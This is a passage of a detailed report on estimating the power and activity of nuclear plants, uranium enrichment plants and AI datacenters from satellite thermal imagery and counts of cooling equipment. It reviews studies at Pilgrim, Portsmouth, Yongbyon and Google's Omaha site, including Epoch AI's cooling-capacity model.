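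The researchers' method is accurate to about ±1.1 °C for each temperature, so they warn that a difference within ±2.2 °C may be only measurement error. That threshold is somewhat too strict, because haze and humidity affect both ends of such a short stretch of river almost equally, and those errors largely cancel. Having only five images is a more serious problem. If discharge had no effect, the two discharge days would still be the two warmest one time in ten. The researchers also averaged three neighbouring 30-metre pixels at each point, but the US Geological Survey makes these pixels by resampling 100-metre data, so the three contain little more information than one.

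Without the flow, even a perfect ΔT would not have given the reactor's power.

### A satellite built to measure heat

The United States built a satellite partly to find out how much better outsiders could measure a plant's heat. According to the Multispectral Thermal Imager Project's *Project Overview*, Los Alamos, Sandia National Laboratories and what is now Savannah River National Laboratory developed the Multispectral Thermal Imager (MTI) for the Department of Energy's nonproliferation office, and it launched on 12 March 2000. Its thermal pixels measured 20 metres, so 25 of them would fit in one Landsat pixel. eoPortal's *MTI (Multispectral Thermal Imager)* gives its target accuracy as about 1 °C and reports that the satellite was planned to last one to three years but was still in service after ten.

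Savannah River tested this at five American nuclear plants, with the operators' permission. Garrett's *Monitoring Waste Heat Rejection to the Environment via Remote Sensing* lists their cooling systems: the open ocean at Pilgrim in Massachusetts, a lake at Comanche Peak in Texas, a network of canals at Turkey Point in Florida, a lake fed by a long canal at H. B. Robinson in South Carolina, and natural-draft towers at Vogtle in Georgia. Over about two years, the satellite collected 10 to 33 clear images of these systems, while staff on the ground measured water temperatures, the air inside the towers and the weather.

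The temperatures were less accurate than the designers had hoped, at least at Pilgrim. *Assessment of MTI Water Temperature Thermal Discharge Retrievals with Ground Truth* (2002) compares 16 images with buoys and finds a typical error of 3.5 °C at single buoys in open water, or 2.8 °C when three buoys are combined. Some of that error arose because the buoys did not measure the same thin surface layer as the satellite, but the satellite's own error was still 1.7 to 3.4 °C. The water temperature at Pilgrim changes sharply over short distances, so a slightly misplaced pixel gives the wrong reading. This made Pilgrim a hard test, though such changes are normal near any outfall.

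Images of Pilgrim also show why the size or shape of a plume is a poor measure of heat. In one, the current carried the warm water straight out to sea, and in another it carried the water along the shore past the plant's own intake. To interpret such images, Savannah River used a three-dimensional computer simulation of the water. The simulation uses the shape of the seabed or lake, the weather, the currents and the plant's discharge to calculate how warm water rises, spreads, mixes and cools. An analyst can then vary the heat supplied until the simulated surface temperatures match the thermal image. The accuracy of this heat estimate depends on the accuracy of the other inputs, because a wrong amount of heat can offset a wrong current or discharge flow and still produce a match.

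Garrett shows simulated plumes that resemble the real ones at Pilgrim, but gives no estimates of heat output to compare with the plant's records. The work was meant to help operators see whether warm water was returning to the intake. It supports using simulation to interpret thermal images, but doesn't show how accurately an outsider could have estimated the plant's power.

### Estimating heat from a lake

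A plant's heat output is easier to measure when the plant uses a cooling lake, because the heat can't drift out of view. Over a long enough period, nearly all the heat the plant puts into the lake has to leave through the surface.

The best demonstration is a study of a gas-fired plant in Midland, Michigan, which releases 200 to 500 megawatts of heat into a 3.7-square-kilometre lake that partly freezes in winter. In *Thermodynamics of Partially Frozen Cooling Lakes*, Garrett, Casterline and Salvaggio simulated the winter of 2008–09 and checked the results against ice cover estimated on 16 days, mostly from aircraft and a camera on a nearby roof. They then changed the heat supplied to the simulated lake while keeping the weather the same.

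| Heat supplied, compared with the real plant | Average ice cover over the winter |
|---|---|
| None | 96% |
| Half | 75% |
| Actual amount | 56% |
| Double | 20% |
| Triple | 6% |

The relationship is nearly a straight line, so average ice cover is a fairly good guide to average power. A single image isn't a good guide, because ice cover can change quickly. It measured 5 per cent on 16 February and 91 per cent eight days later. When the researchers varied their assumptions about snow and the sky's radiation, the simulated average ice cover for the days with measurements ranged from 60 to 70 per cent. On the scale in the table, that difference corresponds to roughly a quarter of the plant's heat. An outsider would need the lake's shape and depth, its circulation, a winter of weather records and repeated images. At Yongbyon, where open water in the frozen river helped analysts decide whether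 a reactor was running, an outsider would also need to account for the river's flow.

Another method estimates heat loss from the mottled pattern that warm water shows in a sharp thermal image. The pattern forms as the water loses heat to the air, because cooled patches sink and warmer water rises between them. In *Direct measurement of heat flux from cooling lake thermal imagery*, Garrett, Villa-Aleman and colleagues found that the temperature contrast in this pattern increases with the heat lost per square metre. The method doesn't need accurate absolute temperatures, but it does need the wind speed, because wind breaks up the patches. At Robinson, whose power station releases about 1,800 megawatts of heat into the lake, correcting for wind raised the correlation between contrast and heat loss from 0.58 to 0.89 across 515 images. The researchers had fitted the correction to Robinson data,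 so Comanche Peak was a fairer test, and the correlation there was 0.77 across 660 images.

These images came from a camera on a boat's six-metre mast. A 20-metre satellite pixel would average out the patches. The result is also the total heat leaving one part of the lake, including heat that an unheated lake would lose on the same night. To find the plant's share, an analyst would have to sample the whole surface and subtract the natural loss.

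### Heat from a cooling tower

Mechanical-draft towers, which many datacenters use, are harder to measure than lakes because the hot water is in pipes, though the water balance still holds inside the tower. Even engineers on site can struggle to get the measurements. *Calculation of Nuclear Reactor Cooling Tower Performance With Limited Data Streams* uses a standard model with five inputs: the water's temperature on entering and on leaving, the water flow, the air flow, and the wet-bulb temperature, which combines the outside air's temperature and humidity. A weather station can provide only the wet-bulb temperature.

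An outsider can instead try to work out the heat from the air:

Q = ρₐ F [cₐ(T₂ − T₁) + L(q₂ − q₁)]

In this equation, ρₐ is the density of air, F is the volume of air leaving the tower each second, and cₐ is the specific heat capacity of air. T₁ is the temperature of the outside air and q₁ is the mass of water vapour in each kilogram of it. T₂ and q₂ are the same quantities for the exhaust air. L is the heat needed to evaporate a kilogram of water. The first term in the brackets is the heat that warms the air, and the second is the heat carried off by evaporation.

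For example, if the outside air is at 20 °C and 50 per cent humidity and the exhaust is saturated at 30 °C, each kilogram of exhaust carries about 10 kilojoules more than the outside air because it is warmer and about 47 more because it is wetter. A fan opening 10 metres across that blows this exhaust out at 6 metres per second releases roughly 31 megawatts of heat. An error of 1 °C in the exhaust temperature changes this result by about 9 per cent.

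The difficulty is measuring that exhaust temperature, because thermal cameras barely detect hot air. *Remote technology sees through ice, snow and hot air* (2008) reports that researchers at the Rochester Institute of Technology set out to use the temperatures of the fan blades, their supports and the motor instead. A camera pointed into the tower's throat, the opening around the fan, detects these parts through any condensed vapour above them, and some of the parts also reflect the cold sky. *Radiometric modeling of mechanical draft cooling towers* (Montanaro, Salvaggio and colleagues, 2009) simulated how radiation reflects inside the throat and passes through the plume, and found that apparent temperatures needed corrections of about 1 to 9 °C. In the example above, reading the exhaust 9 °C too cold would cut the heat estimate by more than 60 per cent.

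Savannah River built these corrections into a model for the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the US agency that analyses satellite imagery. Aleman and Garrett (2015) explain in *Operational Cooling Tower Model (CTTool v1.0)* that the agency wanted to estimate activity at suspected weapons sites. Towers at these sites, they write, often release far less heat than they were designed to, and run for long periods with warm water circulating and the fans off.

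The model starts with an assumed temperature for the hot water entering the tower and calculates how much that water would warm and moisten the air passing through. It adjusts the assumed temperature until the calculated exhaust temperature matches the corrected temperature from the image, then calculates the heat from the change in the water or air. The user supplies the airflow when the fans are on, but when they are off, the model calculates how much air would rise through the tower by itself, with some help from the wind.

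The user also has to supply the tower's dimensions, details of the packing inside it, the water flow, which fans are running, the air temperature, humidity, wind and cloud, and the camera angle. If the water flow is unknown, the model can estimate it from the area of the tower's top deck, but any error in that estimate causes an error in the heat estimate.

The correction requires several inputs, including the emissivity of the fan blades. The manual's worked example uses a camera about 100 metres above a tower, with each pixel covering an area 13 centimetres across. Its formula gives a reading 1.8 °C too cold when the target area includes the fan blades and 0.8 °C too cold when it includes only the cavity between them. If the blades' emissivity were 0.8 instead of the assumed 0.9, the 1.8 °C error would grow by 1.1 °C.

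Satellites can't get nearly so close. The fan openings in the manual's two example towers are 4.1 and 6.4 metres wide, so even HotSat's 3.5-metre pixels would mix the throat with the deck and the fan's housing. The model can handle mixed pixels by calculating how much of each surface is in the sensor's view and estimating each surface's temperature separately. But when the sensor views the tower from more than about 45° off vertical, the housing typically hides the throat completely. Aleman and Garrett warn that estimates from the deck and housing alone are much more uncertain.

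Savannah River tested the model on its own towers. *2004 Savannah River Cooling Tower Collection (U)* describes a campaign in which staff measured air and water temperatures around a six-cell tower, photographed it from helicopters with thermal cameras and got each fan's status from the operators' logbooks. With the fan on, the water in one cell cooled by an average of 3.18 °C, and the model predicted 3.17 °C. The typical error in a single case was 0.75 °C, about a quarter of the average. With the fan off, the condition that interested the agency, the water cooled by only 0.81 °C on average and the typical error was 0.72 °C, so single estimates were nearly useless.

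Those tests also left out the hardest step, which is reading the exhaust temperature from a thermal image taken from above. They compared the model with instruments in the tower, so their errors don't include mistakes in that reading.

### Heat from the visible plume

When outsiders can't see into a tower's throat, they can study the white cloud above it instead. In the same weather, a tower that releases more heat makes a larger cloud.

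Savannah River first tried this at Vogtle's natural-draft towers. *Plant Vogtle cooling tower studies* (2000) reports that simulations reproduced large plumes well in steady, known weather, but did less well with small plumes or in gusty conditions. While one reactor was shutting down, infrared images clearly showed its plume getting cooler. But plume volumes estimated from video from three angles were usually 20 to 30 per cent larger than the simulated ones, and in one case twice as large. To estimate a volume from the MTI satellite, an analyst would have needed a large, stable plume, two views from different angles and the plume's shadow.

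*Assessment of Mechanical Draft Cooling Tower Thermal Emissions from Visual Images* (Sobecki, Garrett and colleagues, 2023) describes a later, much larger test at a gas-fired power station in the south-eastern United States. The researchers placed eight cameras on the ground around the station's 12-cell mechanical-draft tower, and software marked the plume in each photograph. They then divided the space above the tower into small cubes, removed every cube that any camera showed to be clear, and used the remaining cubes to estimate the plume's volume at 289 moments.

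For each one, they simulated the plume with a low exhaust temperature, then raised the temperature until the simulated cloud was as large as the real one. They used the heat output in that simulation as their estimate. They could check it against operating data from the plant, where 13.9 cubic metres of water per second passed through the tower and cooled by 6 to 11 °C. That works out to about 350 to 640 megawatts of heat.

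Sobecki and colleagues put the average error at 6 to 12 per cent, depending on the weather data. With averaged readings from 11 regional airports, the estimates averaged 343 megawatts and the measurements 378. Single estimates were far less reliable, with an average error of 103 megawatts. Averaging many cases reduces random errors, and the researchers found that 50 plumes gave most of the benefit of all 289.

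Averaging over many plumes does not remove a consistent error in the weather data. The droplets evaporate once enough dry air mixes in, so the size of the cloud depends heavily on the dewpoint depression, the gap between the air's temperature and the temperature at which it would become saturated. An error of 1 °C in the average gap changes the average heat estimate by 17 per cent. When the researchers used weather data from only the six urban or military airports, the estimate was 2 per cent too low. With data from the five rural airports, it was 21 per cent too low, well outside the range they give as the average error. They don't know why the urban airports worked better, and they could identify the better set only because they knew the true heat output, which an outsider would not know.

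The method also used the number of fans running at each moment and the speed of the exhaust. A ground camera or a sharp satellite image might show how many fans are running, but an outsider would have to estimate the exhaust speed from the equipment. The method also had eight cameras around the site, a large advantage over a satellite, which usually gets one view at a time.

In a follow-up study, *Multi-Modal Machine Learning to Predict the Energy Discharge Levels*, Sobecki, Deschaine and d'Entremont (2024) tried to make the single estimates more accurate. They report that errors in the original estimates reached 118 per cent and that the model explained only 36 per cent of the variation in measured heat. Adjusting how quickly the simulated plume draws in outside air barely helped, even after 867,000 runs. They then trained a small neural network on the plume volumes, weather and plant data.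 The network explained more than 95 per cent of the variation, including in cases held back from training.

But those cases came from the same tower, and the network had been trained on measurements of that tower's heat output. The researchers note that they would have to test the approach at other sites before anyone could rely on it there. If a plant's operator releases no such measurements, an analyst would have to use a network trained elsewhere, which might not work.

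## What did thermal images of uranium enrichment plants reveal?

A gaseous-diffusion plant, an older kind of uranium enrichment plant, resembles a datacenter more than a reactor does. It consists of huge flat-roofed buildings full of machines that turn electricity into heat, and most of that heat leaves through cooling towers.

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Fuel for most power reactors contains 3 to 5 per cent, and weapons-grade uranium contains about 90 per cent. In a diffusion plant, compressors force uranium hexafluoride gas through porous barriers that the lighter molecules cross slightly faster. Each pass enriches the gas so little that the plant needs thousands in a row. According to *Uses of Commercial Satellite Imagery in FMCT Verification* (Zhang, 2000), more than 90 per cent of the electricity becomes heat that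 the plant must remove. The American plant at Portsmouth, Ohio, used about 2,260 megawatts at full capacity, or roughly 6 kilowatts per square metre of its process buildings.

Datacenters may soon replace two of these plants. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026) describes plans for a 10-gigawatt datacenter at the Portsmouth site, and ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026) reports plans for a 1.8-gigawatt AI campus at the Paducah plant.

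### Plumes and hot roofs

Around 2000, diplomats were discussing a treaty to ban the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. *Using commercial imaging satellites to detect the operation of plutonium-production reactors* (Zhang and von Hippel, 2000) tested whether commercial satellites could help confirm that production plants had shut down. It used declassified photographs from Corona, an American spy satellite programme, to show what satellites with 1-metre pixels could detect. Zhang's own paper reproduces one from September 1971, in which white plumes rise from the cooling towers of two plutonium reactors at Tomsk-7 in Siberia.

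Thermal images from Landsat 5, an older satellite with 120-metre pixels, showed that the roofs of large diffusion plants were detectably warm. The roofs are warm because operators heat the uranium hexafluoride gas to keep it from solidifying, typically to above 70 °C. Zhang cites an air temperature of 80 °C around the machinery at Tricastin in France. Plumes from the Portsmouth towers also appeared in a thermal image, because their droplets, unlike water vapour, radiate strongly at the wavelengths the sensor detects.

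Zhang and von Hippel (2000), in *Using Commercial Observation Satellites to Verify that Uranium Enrichment Gaseous Diffusion Plants are Not Operating*, concluded that such images can show whether a large plant is running if its operators make no significant effort to conceal it. But Zhang also reports two cases in which Landsat 5 detected nothing. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, obtained images of a 60-megawatt research reactor near New York, one taken while it was running and one while it was off, and found no convincing heat signature in the first. Zhang found no warm roof in a 1989 image of China's diffusion plant at Lanzhou. The plant may have been off, or its building, only about 60 metres wide, may have been too narrow for the pixels. As at Yongbyon, a cold image is therefore poor evidence of the shutdown that a treaty's inspectors would need to confirm.

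### Two images of Portsmouth

Adam Bernstein, of Sandia National Laboratories, studied the Portsmouth roofs in more detail in *Monitoring Large Enrichment Plants Using Thermal Imagery from Commercial Satellites* (2001). He started with about 200 archived Landsat 5 images from 1988 to 1998 and rejected those that were cloudy or corrupted or had no preview, which left 50, about five a year. He analysed two of these, one from a cold, windy day in 1991 and one from a mild, calm day in 1994.

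| Process building | Roof above scene average, 16 February 1991 | Roof above scene average, 12 March 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| 333 | 11.8 °C | 21.7 °C |
| 330 | 11.6 °C | 19.7 °C |
| 326 | 11.1 °C | 17.7 °C |

The scene averages were −7.7 °C in 1991 and 4.4 °C in 1994. To estimate how much of the extra warmth came from the machinery, Bernstein set the heat conducted up through the roof equal to the heat the roof loses to its surroundings:

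K(T_int − T_roof)/Δx = C(T_roof − T_air) + εσ(T_roof⁴ − T_air⁴)

T_int is the temperature just below the ceiling, T_roof is the temperature of the roof's outer surface, and T_air is the outside air temperature. K is the roof's thermal conductivity (0.5 watts per metre per °C) and Δx is its thickness (0.1 metres). C is the rate at which still air removes heat (10 watts per square metre per °C), ε is the emissivity (0.9), and σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, which relates temperature to radiated power. The last term requires temperatures in kelvins.

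Bernstein assumed a ceiling temperature of 60 °C, based partly on conversations with plant officials. With outside air at 4 °C, the equation gives a roof temperature of 18 °C, 14 °C warmer than the air. Each square metre of roof then loses about 210 watts, two-thirds to the air and one-third by radiation. In 35 °C summer air, the roof would still be 6 °C warmer than its surroundings.

Those 210 watts are about 3.5 per cent of the power the plant used per square metre at full capacity. The roof's temperature depends on how hot the hall is. Operators have to keep a diffusion hall hot however hard the compressors are working, so a warm roof is a sign of activity but a poor measure of load.

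The equation leaves out sun and wind, which Bernstein added separately. For 1994, he assumed sunlight of 330 watts per square metre and a roof that absorbed a quarter of it, which raised the predicted temperature from 18 to 23 °C. The roofs measured 22 to 26 °C. For 1991, he assumed a wind of 6.7 metres per second, enough to cool the roofs by about 14 °C. Both results roughly match the images, but Bernstein calls the agreement fortuitous, because he didn't know how much sunlight the roof absorbed and had picked a wind speed that fitted.

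Sunlight could easily have accounted for more of the roof's warming, and machinery for less. Bernstein's conductivity value is closer to that of brick, though he describes it as that of a fairly good insulator. Materials sold as insulation typically conduct about a tenth as much. The real roof had layers of tar, paper, insulation and gravel. If 3 of its 10 centimetres were insulating board, the machinery would have warmed it by about 5 °C instead of 14. A dark roof could have absorbed enough sunlight to supply the rest, even at 9.45 in the morning, when Landsat passed over.

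The study has no image of the same buildings with nothing running inside. Bernstein acknowledges that in sunshine even an idle building would be much warmer than the ground, because a hollow building can't absorb and spread heat as the earth does. The WISE Uranium Project, which lists the world's enrichment plants, says that Portsmouth closed in May 2001, so later Landsat images of the empty halls could provide the comparison. Night images would also help.

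The same uncertainty affects a later use of the method. In Arms Control Wonk's *The Jinkouhe Gaseous Diffusion Plant is hot!* (2015), Catherine Dill found that two long diffusion halls in Sichuan, China, were warmer than their surroundings in a Landsat 8 image. Dill took this as a sign that the plant was still running and hadn't switched to cooler centrifuges. But the article gives no temperatures and doesn't compare the halls with other large roofs, which the sun would also have warmed.

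### Looking for a change of purpose

Portsmouth made weapons-grade uranium until 20 November 1992, then switched to fuel for power reactors. The gas passed first through building 333 and then through building 330, where it reached the 4 to 5 per cent enrichment needed for fuel. Building 326 held roughly 2,280 further stages, which enriched it to above 90 per cent. According to plant records, 85 to 90 per cent of the stages running there in 1991 were off in 1994. Bernstein could therefore check whether a known change in the plant's purpose had altered the heat it gave off.

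Building 326 was 0.6 °C cooler than building 333 in the 1991 image and 4.0 °C cooler in the 1994 image. One would expect this change, but Bernstein did not consider it conclusive. The image supplier's smoothing of the data and mixed pixels at the building's edges could together have made 326 seem up to 2 °C too cool. A 5 per cent change in one roof's emissivity could have shifted its reading by another 2 to 3 °C, and nobody had measured any roof's emissivity. Wind may also have hidden a difference that already existed in 1991.

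Building 330 gives a further reason for doubt. It was still needed for reactor fuel, yet it went from 0.2 °C cooler than building 333 to 2.0 °C cooler, so a change about half as large as the one at building 326 appeared without a comparable shutdown. Bernstein describes the shift at 326 as four standard deviations, but that figure treats 30 small pixels on each roof as separate measurements. The supplier had produced these from 120-metre pixels, and the 30 on each roof cover less area than two of the originals.

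Even with most of its stages off, building 326 was 17.7 °C warmer than the scene average. An analyst who compared it only with the surrounding land would have judged it to be running normally. The remaining stages and the pipe heaters may have kept the hall warm, or the sun may have supplied much of the heat. An analyst could detect the drop in activity, if at all, only by comparing the building with a similar one next door.

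Even a reliable difference of 4 °C would have revealed the plant's purpose only to someone who knew what building 326 was for, and repairs or weak demand could also have cooled the building. The clue depended on the plant using machines in a separate building to make weapons-grade uranium, which operators don't have to do. Bernstein describes batch recycling, in which operators feed enriched gas back into the start of the same stages until it is enriched enough for weapons. This is difficult in a large diffusion plant, which holds a lot of gas and takes months to settle, but the same buildings would be warm whether or not the uranium was for weapons. Bernstein adds that thermal images at virtually any resolution would not show operators rearranging the stages inside one building.

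For reactors, Zhang suggests looking at the timing of shutdowns instead. Operators who want weapons-grade plutonium remove the fuel after it has produced about 1,000 megawatt-days of heat per tonne, while fuel in a power reactor that uses enriched uranium produces 30,000 to 60,000. A supposed power reactor that shuts down unusually often might therefore be making plutonium for weapons.

### Why centrifuge plants escaped

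Most enrichment plants now use centrifuges, which separate the two kinds of uranium by spinning the gas. Bernstein estimated that a centrifuge plant used about a tenth as much energy as a diffusion plant with the same output and had about a tenth of the roof area. On those figures, the two plants would give off similar heat per square metre of roof. The main obstacle to detecting a centrifuge plant is its small size, since the whole plant would fit in about one Landsat 5 pixel.

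Modern centrifuges are even harder to detect. According to Acamedia's *Uranium Enrichment*, diffusion uses about 2,500 kilowatt-hours per separative work unit, the standard measure of enrichment output, while centrifuges use only 50. At that rate, a centrifuge plant could match Portsmouth's full output with about 47 megawatts. Centrifuges also run at such low gas pressures that the uranium hexafluoride doesn't solidify at room temperature, so the hall doesn't need to be kept hot.

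Zhang estimated that detecting a centrifuge plant's warm roof would require 20-metre pixels and a sensitivity of 0.1 °C. HotSat's 3.5-metre pixels are easily small enough, but its 2 °C threshold is twenty times too high.

Analysts have nevertheless looked for signs of enrichment in thermal images of the centrifuge plant at Yongbyon, which also has reactors. 38 North's *North Korea's Yongbyon Facility* (2017) reports that the building was unusually warm in September and October 2016, but the group couldn't tell whether the heat came from centrifuges or maintenance work. Beyond Parallel concluded from images taken in March and April 2021 that enrichment was continuing and might have increased slightly. In early 2022, it said only that the plant was occupied and not necessarily operating. CSIS later compared two years of Landsat images with other evidence and found that heat at the plant only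 occasionally matched known periods of operation. In March 2025, 38 North cited melted snow at the plant as a sign of activity, but ordinary heating can also melt snow.

### What carries over to datacenters

The same basic physics applies to datacenters, where cooling equipment that is releasing heat is good evidence that machines are drawing power. Bernstein's comparison between neighbouring buildings is also useful there, since many AI campuses consist of several nearly identical buildings.

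Datacenters lack the hot roofs of diffusion plants because diffusion halls had to be hot, while datacenter operators keep their halls cool enough for electronics and staff. If a hall is at 25 °C and the outside air is at 4 °C, a roof like Portsmouth's would be about 5 °C warmer than the air, according to Bernstein's equation. A modern insulated roof that passes 0.3 watts per square metre for each degree of difference would be less than half a degree warmer. On a 35 °C day, the hall would cool the roof slightly. Chillers or cooling towers could remove the heat from hundreds of megawatts of computing while the roof over the servers looked no different from a warehouse's.

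An observer also can't reliably estimate a plant's output from its heat without knowing what machines are inside. Centrifuges would need 47 megawatts to match Portsmouth's output, but diffusion would produce only a fiftieth as much enrichment with the same power. Similarly, newer AI processors do more computation per unit of energy, so even an accurate estimate of a datacenter's power would not give the amount of computation without some knowledge of its chips.

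Bernstein thought five to ten clear images a year would be enough for a diffusion plant, because restarting part of one takes at least several months. A datacenter's operators can start or stop a large computing job in minutes, so two images taken a month apart could show the same load and miss entirely different work done in between.

The Portsmouth clue to a plant's purpose is the hardest finding to apply to datacenters. Switching to reactor fuel left most of the machinery in one Portsmouth building idle, but a company can train a model and then serve users on the same chips in the same hall. If a company used separate buildings for training and serving, and an outsider knew which was which, a difference in heat between them might show which job was using more power.

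## How large a load can a datacenter's cooling equipment carry?

A datacenter's roof may show little heat, but its cooling equipment usually stands outdoors, where an analyst can count and measure it to estimate the site's cooling capacity. The load at any given moment may be much lower.

### From the chip to the outside air

The engineering society ASHRAE describes liquid-cooled plates on the chips as the industry standard for AI. The coolant passes its heat to the building's water in a coolant distribution unit, which contains pumps and a heat exchanger that keeps the two liquids apart. *Datacenter Anatomy Part 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and colleagues, 2025) reports that one unit typically handles more than 1 megawatt, enough for about eight of Nvidia's 120-kilowatt racks. Components without plates warm the air in the hall. Fans blow that air across coils carrying cool water, so this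 heat usually ends up in the building's water too.

If the weather is cool enough and the chips tolerate warm water, the building's water can release its heat through an outdoor tower or dry cooler without refrigeration. ASHRAE considers this practical in many climates. When conditions don't allow it, the water goes through a chiller, where a refrigerant absorbs its heat and evaporates. A compressor squeezes the vapour, which makes it hot enough to release its heat in a second heat exchanger, the condenser. A valve then lowers the refrigerant's pressure, which cools it, and the cycle repeats. Air-cooled chillers use outside air to cool the condenser, while water-cooled chillers use water from the cooling tower.

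One air-cooled chiller that Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe removes 2 megawatts of heat from the building's water and draws 500 kilowatts of electricity when the outside air is at 35 °C, so it releases about 2.5 megawatts of heat outdoors. Water-cooled chillers are more efficient, removing roughly seven units of heat for each unit of electricity.

### Telling the machines apart from above

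Analysts identify cooling equipment in ordinary satellite photographs because even HotSat's 3.5-metre thermal pixels are too coarse to show small fans. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* advises looking at the fans first. A cooling tower has a few large fans in a rectangular block, while an air-cooled chiller is a box with a grid of small ones. The small fans usually show up clearly only in images with pixels smaller than 30 centimetres. Backup generators are also long boxes in rows beside the building, but they have no visible fans.

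| Equipment | Appearance from above | Heat one large unit can remove |
|---|---|---|
| Evaporative cooling tower | A few large fans, often in a row | About 7–8 MW per cell (the section under one fan) |
| Air-cooled chiller | Box with a grid of small fans | About 2 MW with 18 fans |
| Dry cooler | Much the same as an air-cooled chiller | Up to 2 MW with more than 20 fans |
| Water-cooled chiller | Usually indoors and out of sight | Up to 15–20 MW |

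The capacities, which come from Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, show which identification mistakes matter most. An analyst who mistakes a dry cooler for an air-cooled chiller will still get the capacity about right, since each removes around 0.1 megawatts per fan, but will overestimate the site's total electricity use because a dry cooler has no compressor. Mistaking air-cooled equipment with large fans for evaporative towers can cause a far larger error. Analysts can't see water-cooled chillers, but this matters less because all the chillers' heat leaves through visible towers.

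When the type of equipment is unclear, a construction permit may name it. The research group Epoch AI, whose database of AI datacenters relies heavily on satellite images, also uses video and thermal images from drones to identify equipment.

### Epoch AI's cooling model

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how to turn a count of cooling units into an estimate of power. The researchers collected specifications for hundreds of cooling products and fitted regressions, equations that predict a unit's capacity from features visible in an image. For an air-cooled chiller, the main feature is the number of fans. Towers have a separate equation, and the features used across the model include fan diameter and the floor area of the whole unit. The analyst multiplies the predicted capacity of one unit by the number of units, then applies two formulas:

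IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the power used by servers and network equipment. The cooling system must also remove heat from power supplies and lighting, so its capacity has to be somewhat larger than the IT power. This extra capacity is the cooling overhead.

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is usually calculated as a site's total energy use over some period divided by the energy its IT equipment used. Peak PUE is the most power the whole facility can draw divided by the most its IT equipment can draw. It tends to be higher than average PUE because cooling takes more electricity on hot days. Google's datacenters averaged a PUE of 1.09 in 2025, but Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, including Google, and 1.4 for other operators unless it has better information.

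Suppose a building has 50 air-cooled chillers that can each remove 2 megawatts of heat, or 100 megawatts in all. Dividing by a cooling overhead of 1.1 gives an IT power of about 91 megawatts, and multiplying that by a peak PUE of 1.4 gives a total facility power of 127 megawatts. The total exceeds 100 megawatts because the chillers also use electricity and release the resulting heat directly outdoors. At 500 kilowatts each on a 35 °C day, they would draw 25 megawatts. Adding that to the 100 megawatts used inside gives 125 megawatts, close to the 127 megawatts calculated from PUE.

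Epoch AI checks its results against chip counts when it can get them. It multiplies the number of chips by the server power per chip, then by 1.14 to account for other IT equipment. It considers this method more trustworthy than the cooling model, but companies seldom disclose how many chips a building holds.

### Checking the model at Omaha

The method's most striking success is at a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska. Epoch AI shows an image of one building with seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and states that its model gives a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit document gives the towers' maximum water flow as 144,480 US gallons per minute. By an industry rule of thumb, every 3 gallons per minute corresponds to 4,396 watts of heat removal:

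144,480 / 3 × 4,396 watts ≈ 212 megawatts

The two figures differ by less than 1 per cent, but they can't both describe seven towers. The draft permit from the Nebraska Department of Environment and Energy (2025) lists 14 towers in two buildings. Each tower has two cells, and each cell circulates 5,160 gallons per minute, so the 144,480 is the total for all 28 cells. The seven towers at one building would circulate half as much and remove about 106 megawatts.

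Most likely, the model's 210.5 megawatts also covers both buildings and the image caption is wrong. If 14 cells removed 210.5 megawatts, each would have to remove 15 megawatts, about twice what a large datacenter tower cell normally can. With 28 cells, each would remove 7.5 megawatts, which is typical. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues show another Google site where 28 cells serve about 200 megawatts of IT power.

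Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* listing also fits this explanation, since it gives each building an IT power of 79 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Google Council Bluffs (East)* listing gives the same average for three buildings at a similar site in Iowa, where the third building also has seven towers. The Iowa listing doesn't independently confirm the capacity, but it shows that Epoch AI doesn't normally credit seven such towers with anywhere near 210 megawatts.

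With the caption corrected this way, the model gives about 105 megawatts per building and the permit gives about 106, so they still agree. But anyone who applied the caption's figure as written to a similar building would get an estimate twice as high as it should be.

The permit is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it gives the flow of water and not the amount of heat, which also depends on how much the water cools. The rule of thumb assumes that the water cools by 10 °F (about 5.6 °C). If the same flow cooled by 8 °C, the towers would be removing about 305 megawatts. The water in the power-station tower that Sobecki and colleagues studied cooled by 6 to 11 °C. The Omaha comparison therefore shows that the model reproduces the industry's nominal rating for these towers, but nobody measured how much heat they can remove.

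The gap between 106 megawatts of cooling and 79 megawatts of IT power is wider than Epoch AI's usual assumptions would produce. Part of the reason may be that the rule of thumb includes compressor heat. It uses 15,000 British thermal units per hour for a ton of tower capacity, while a ton of refrigeration is 12,000, and the extra quarter is for heat that the chiller adds. Without that allowance, the towers at each building could remove about 85 megawatts from the building's water, which would leave a reasonable 6 megawatts for power supplies and lighting.

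### How accurate are the estimates?

Epoch AI calculates that 80 per cent of its IT power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 100 megawatts, that means a range of about 71 to 140 megawatts. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that a cooling unit's real capacity could be from half to twice the prediction, depending on the temperatures and flows at which the operator runs it.

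The errors found so far are smaller than a factor of 1.4. Epoch AI describes its estimates as nearly perfect in the two cases where it obtained the true cooling capacity. Where it had another reference, such as IT power calculated from a chip count, the model's predictions were 77 to 118 per cent of the reference value. But the largest error was originally greater, and the researchers tuned the model partly on the same reference data, so this range probably understates the errors at new sites. The factor of 1.4 is a safer guide, though a proper test would need new sites whose capacity the researchers learned only after making their estimates.

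Counting more units doesn't necessarily make the estimate more accurate. A campus often uses hundreds of copies of the same chiller, so if the regression overestimates its capacity by 20 per cent, it makes the same error for every copy.

Other kinds of evidence can narrow the range. For each building at OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Epoch AI compared six estimates of total facility power, some from direct reports and others from its cooling and chip models. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147. For xAI's Colossus in Memphis, which has both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers, the Federation of American Scientists report gives Epoch AI's estimates as roughly 200 to 500 megawatts and describes them as consistent with a published figure of 300. This is weak evidence that the method is accurate, because a range that wide would also be consistent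 with a site of 450 megawatts.

### Where the method fails

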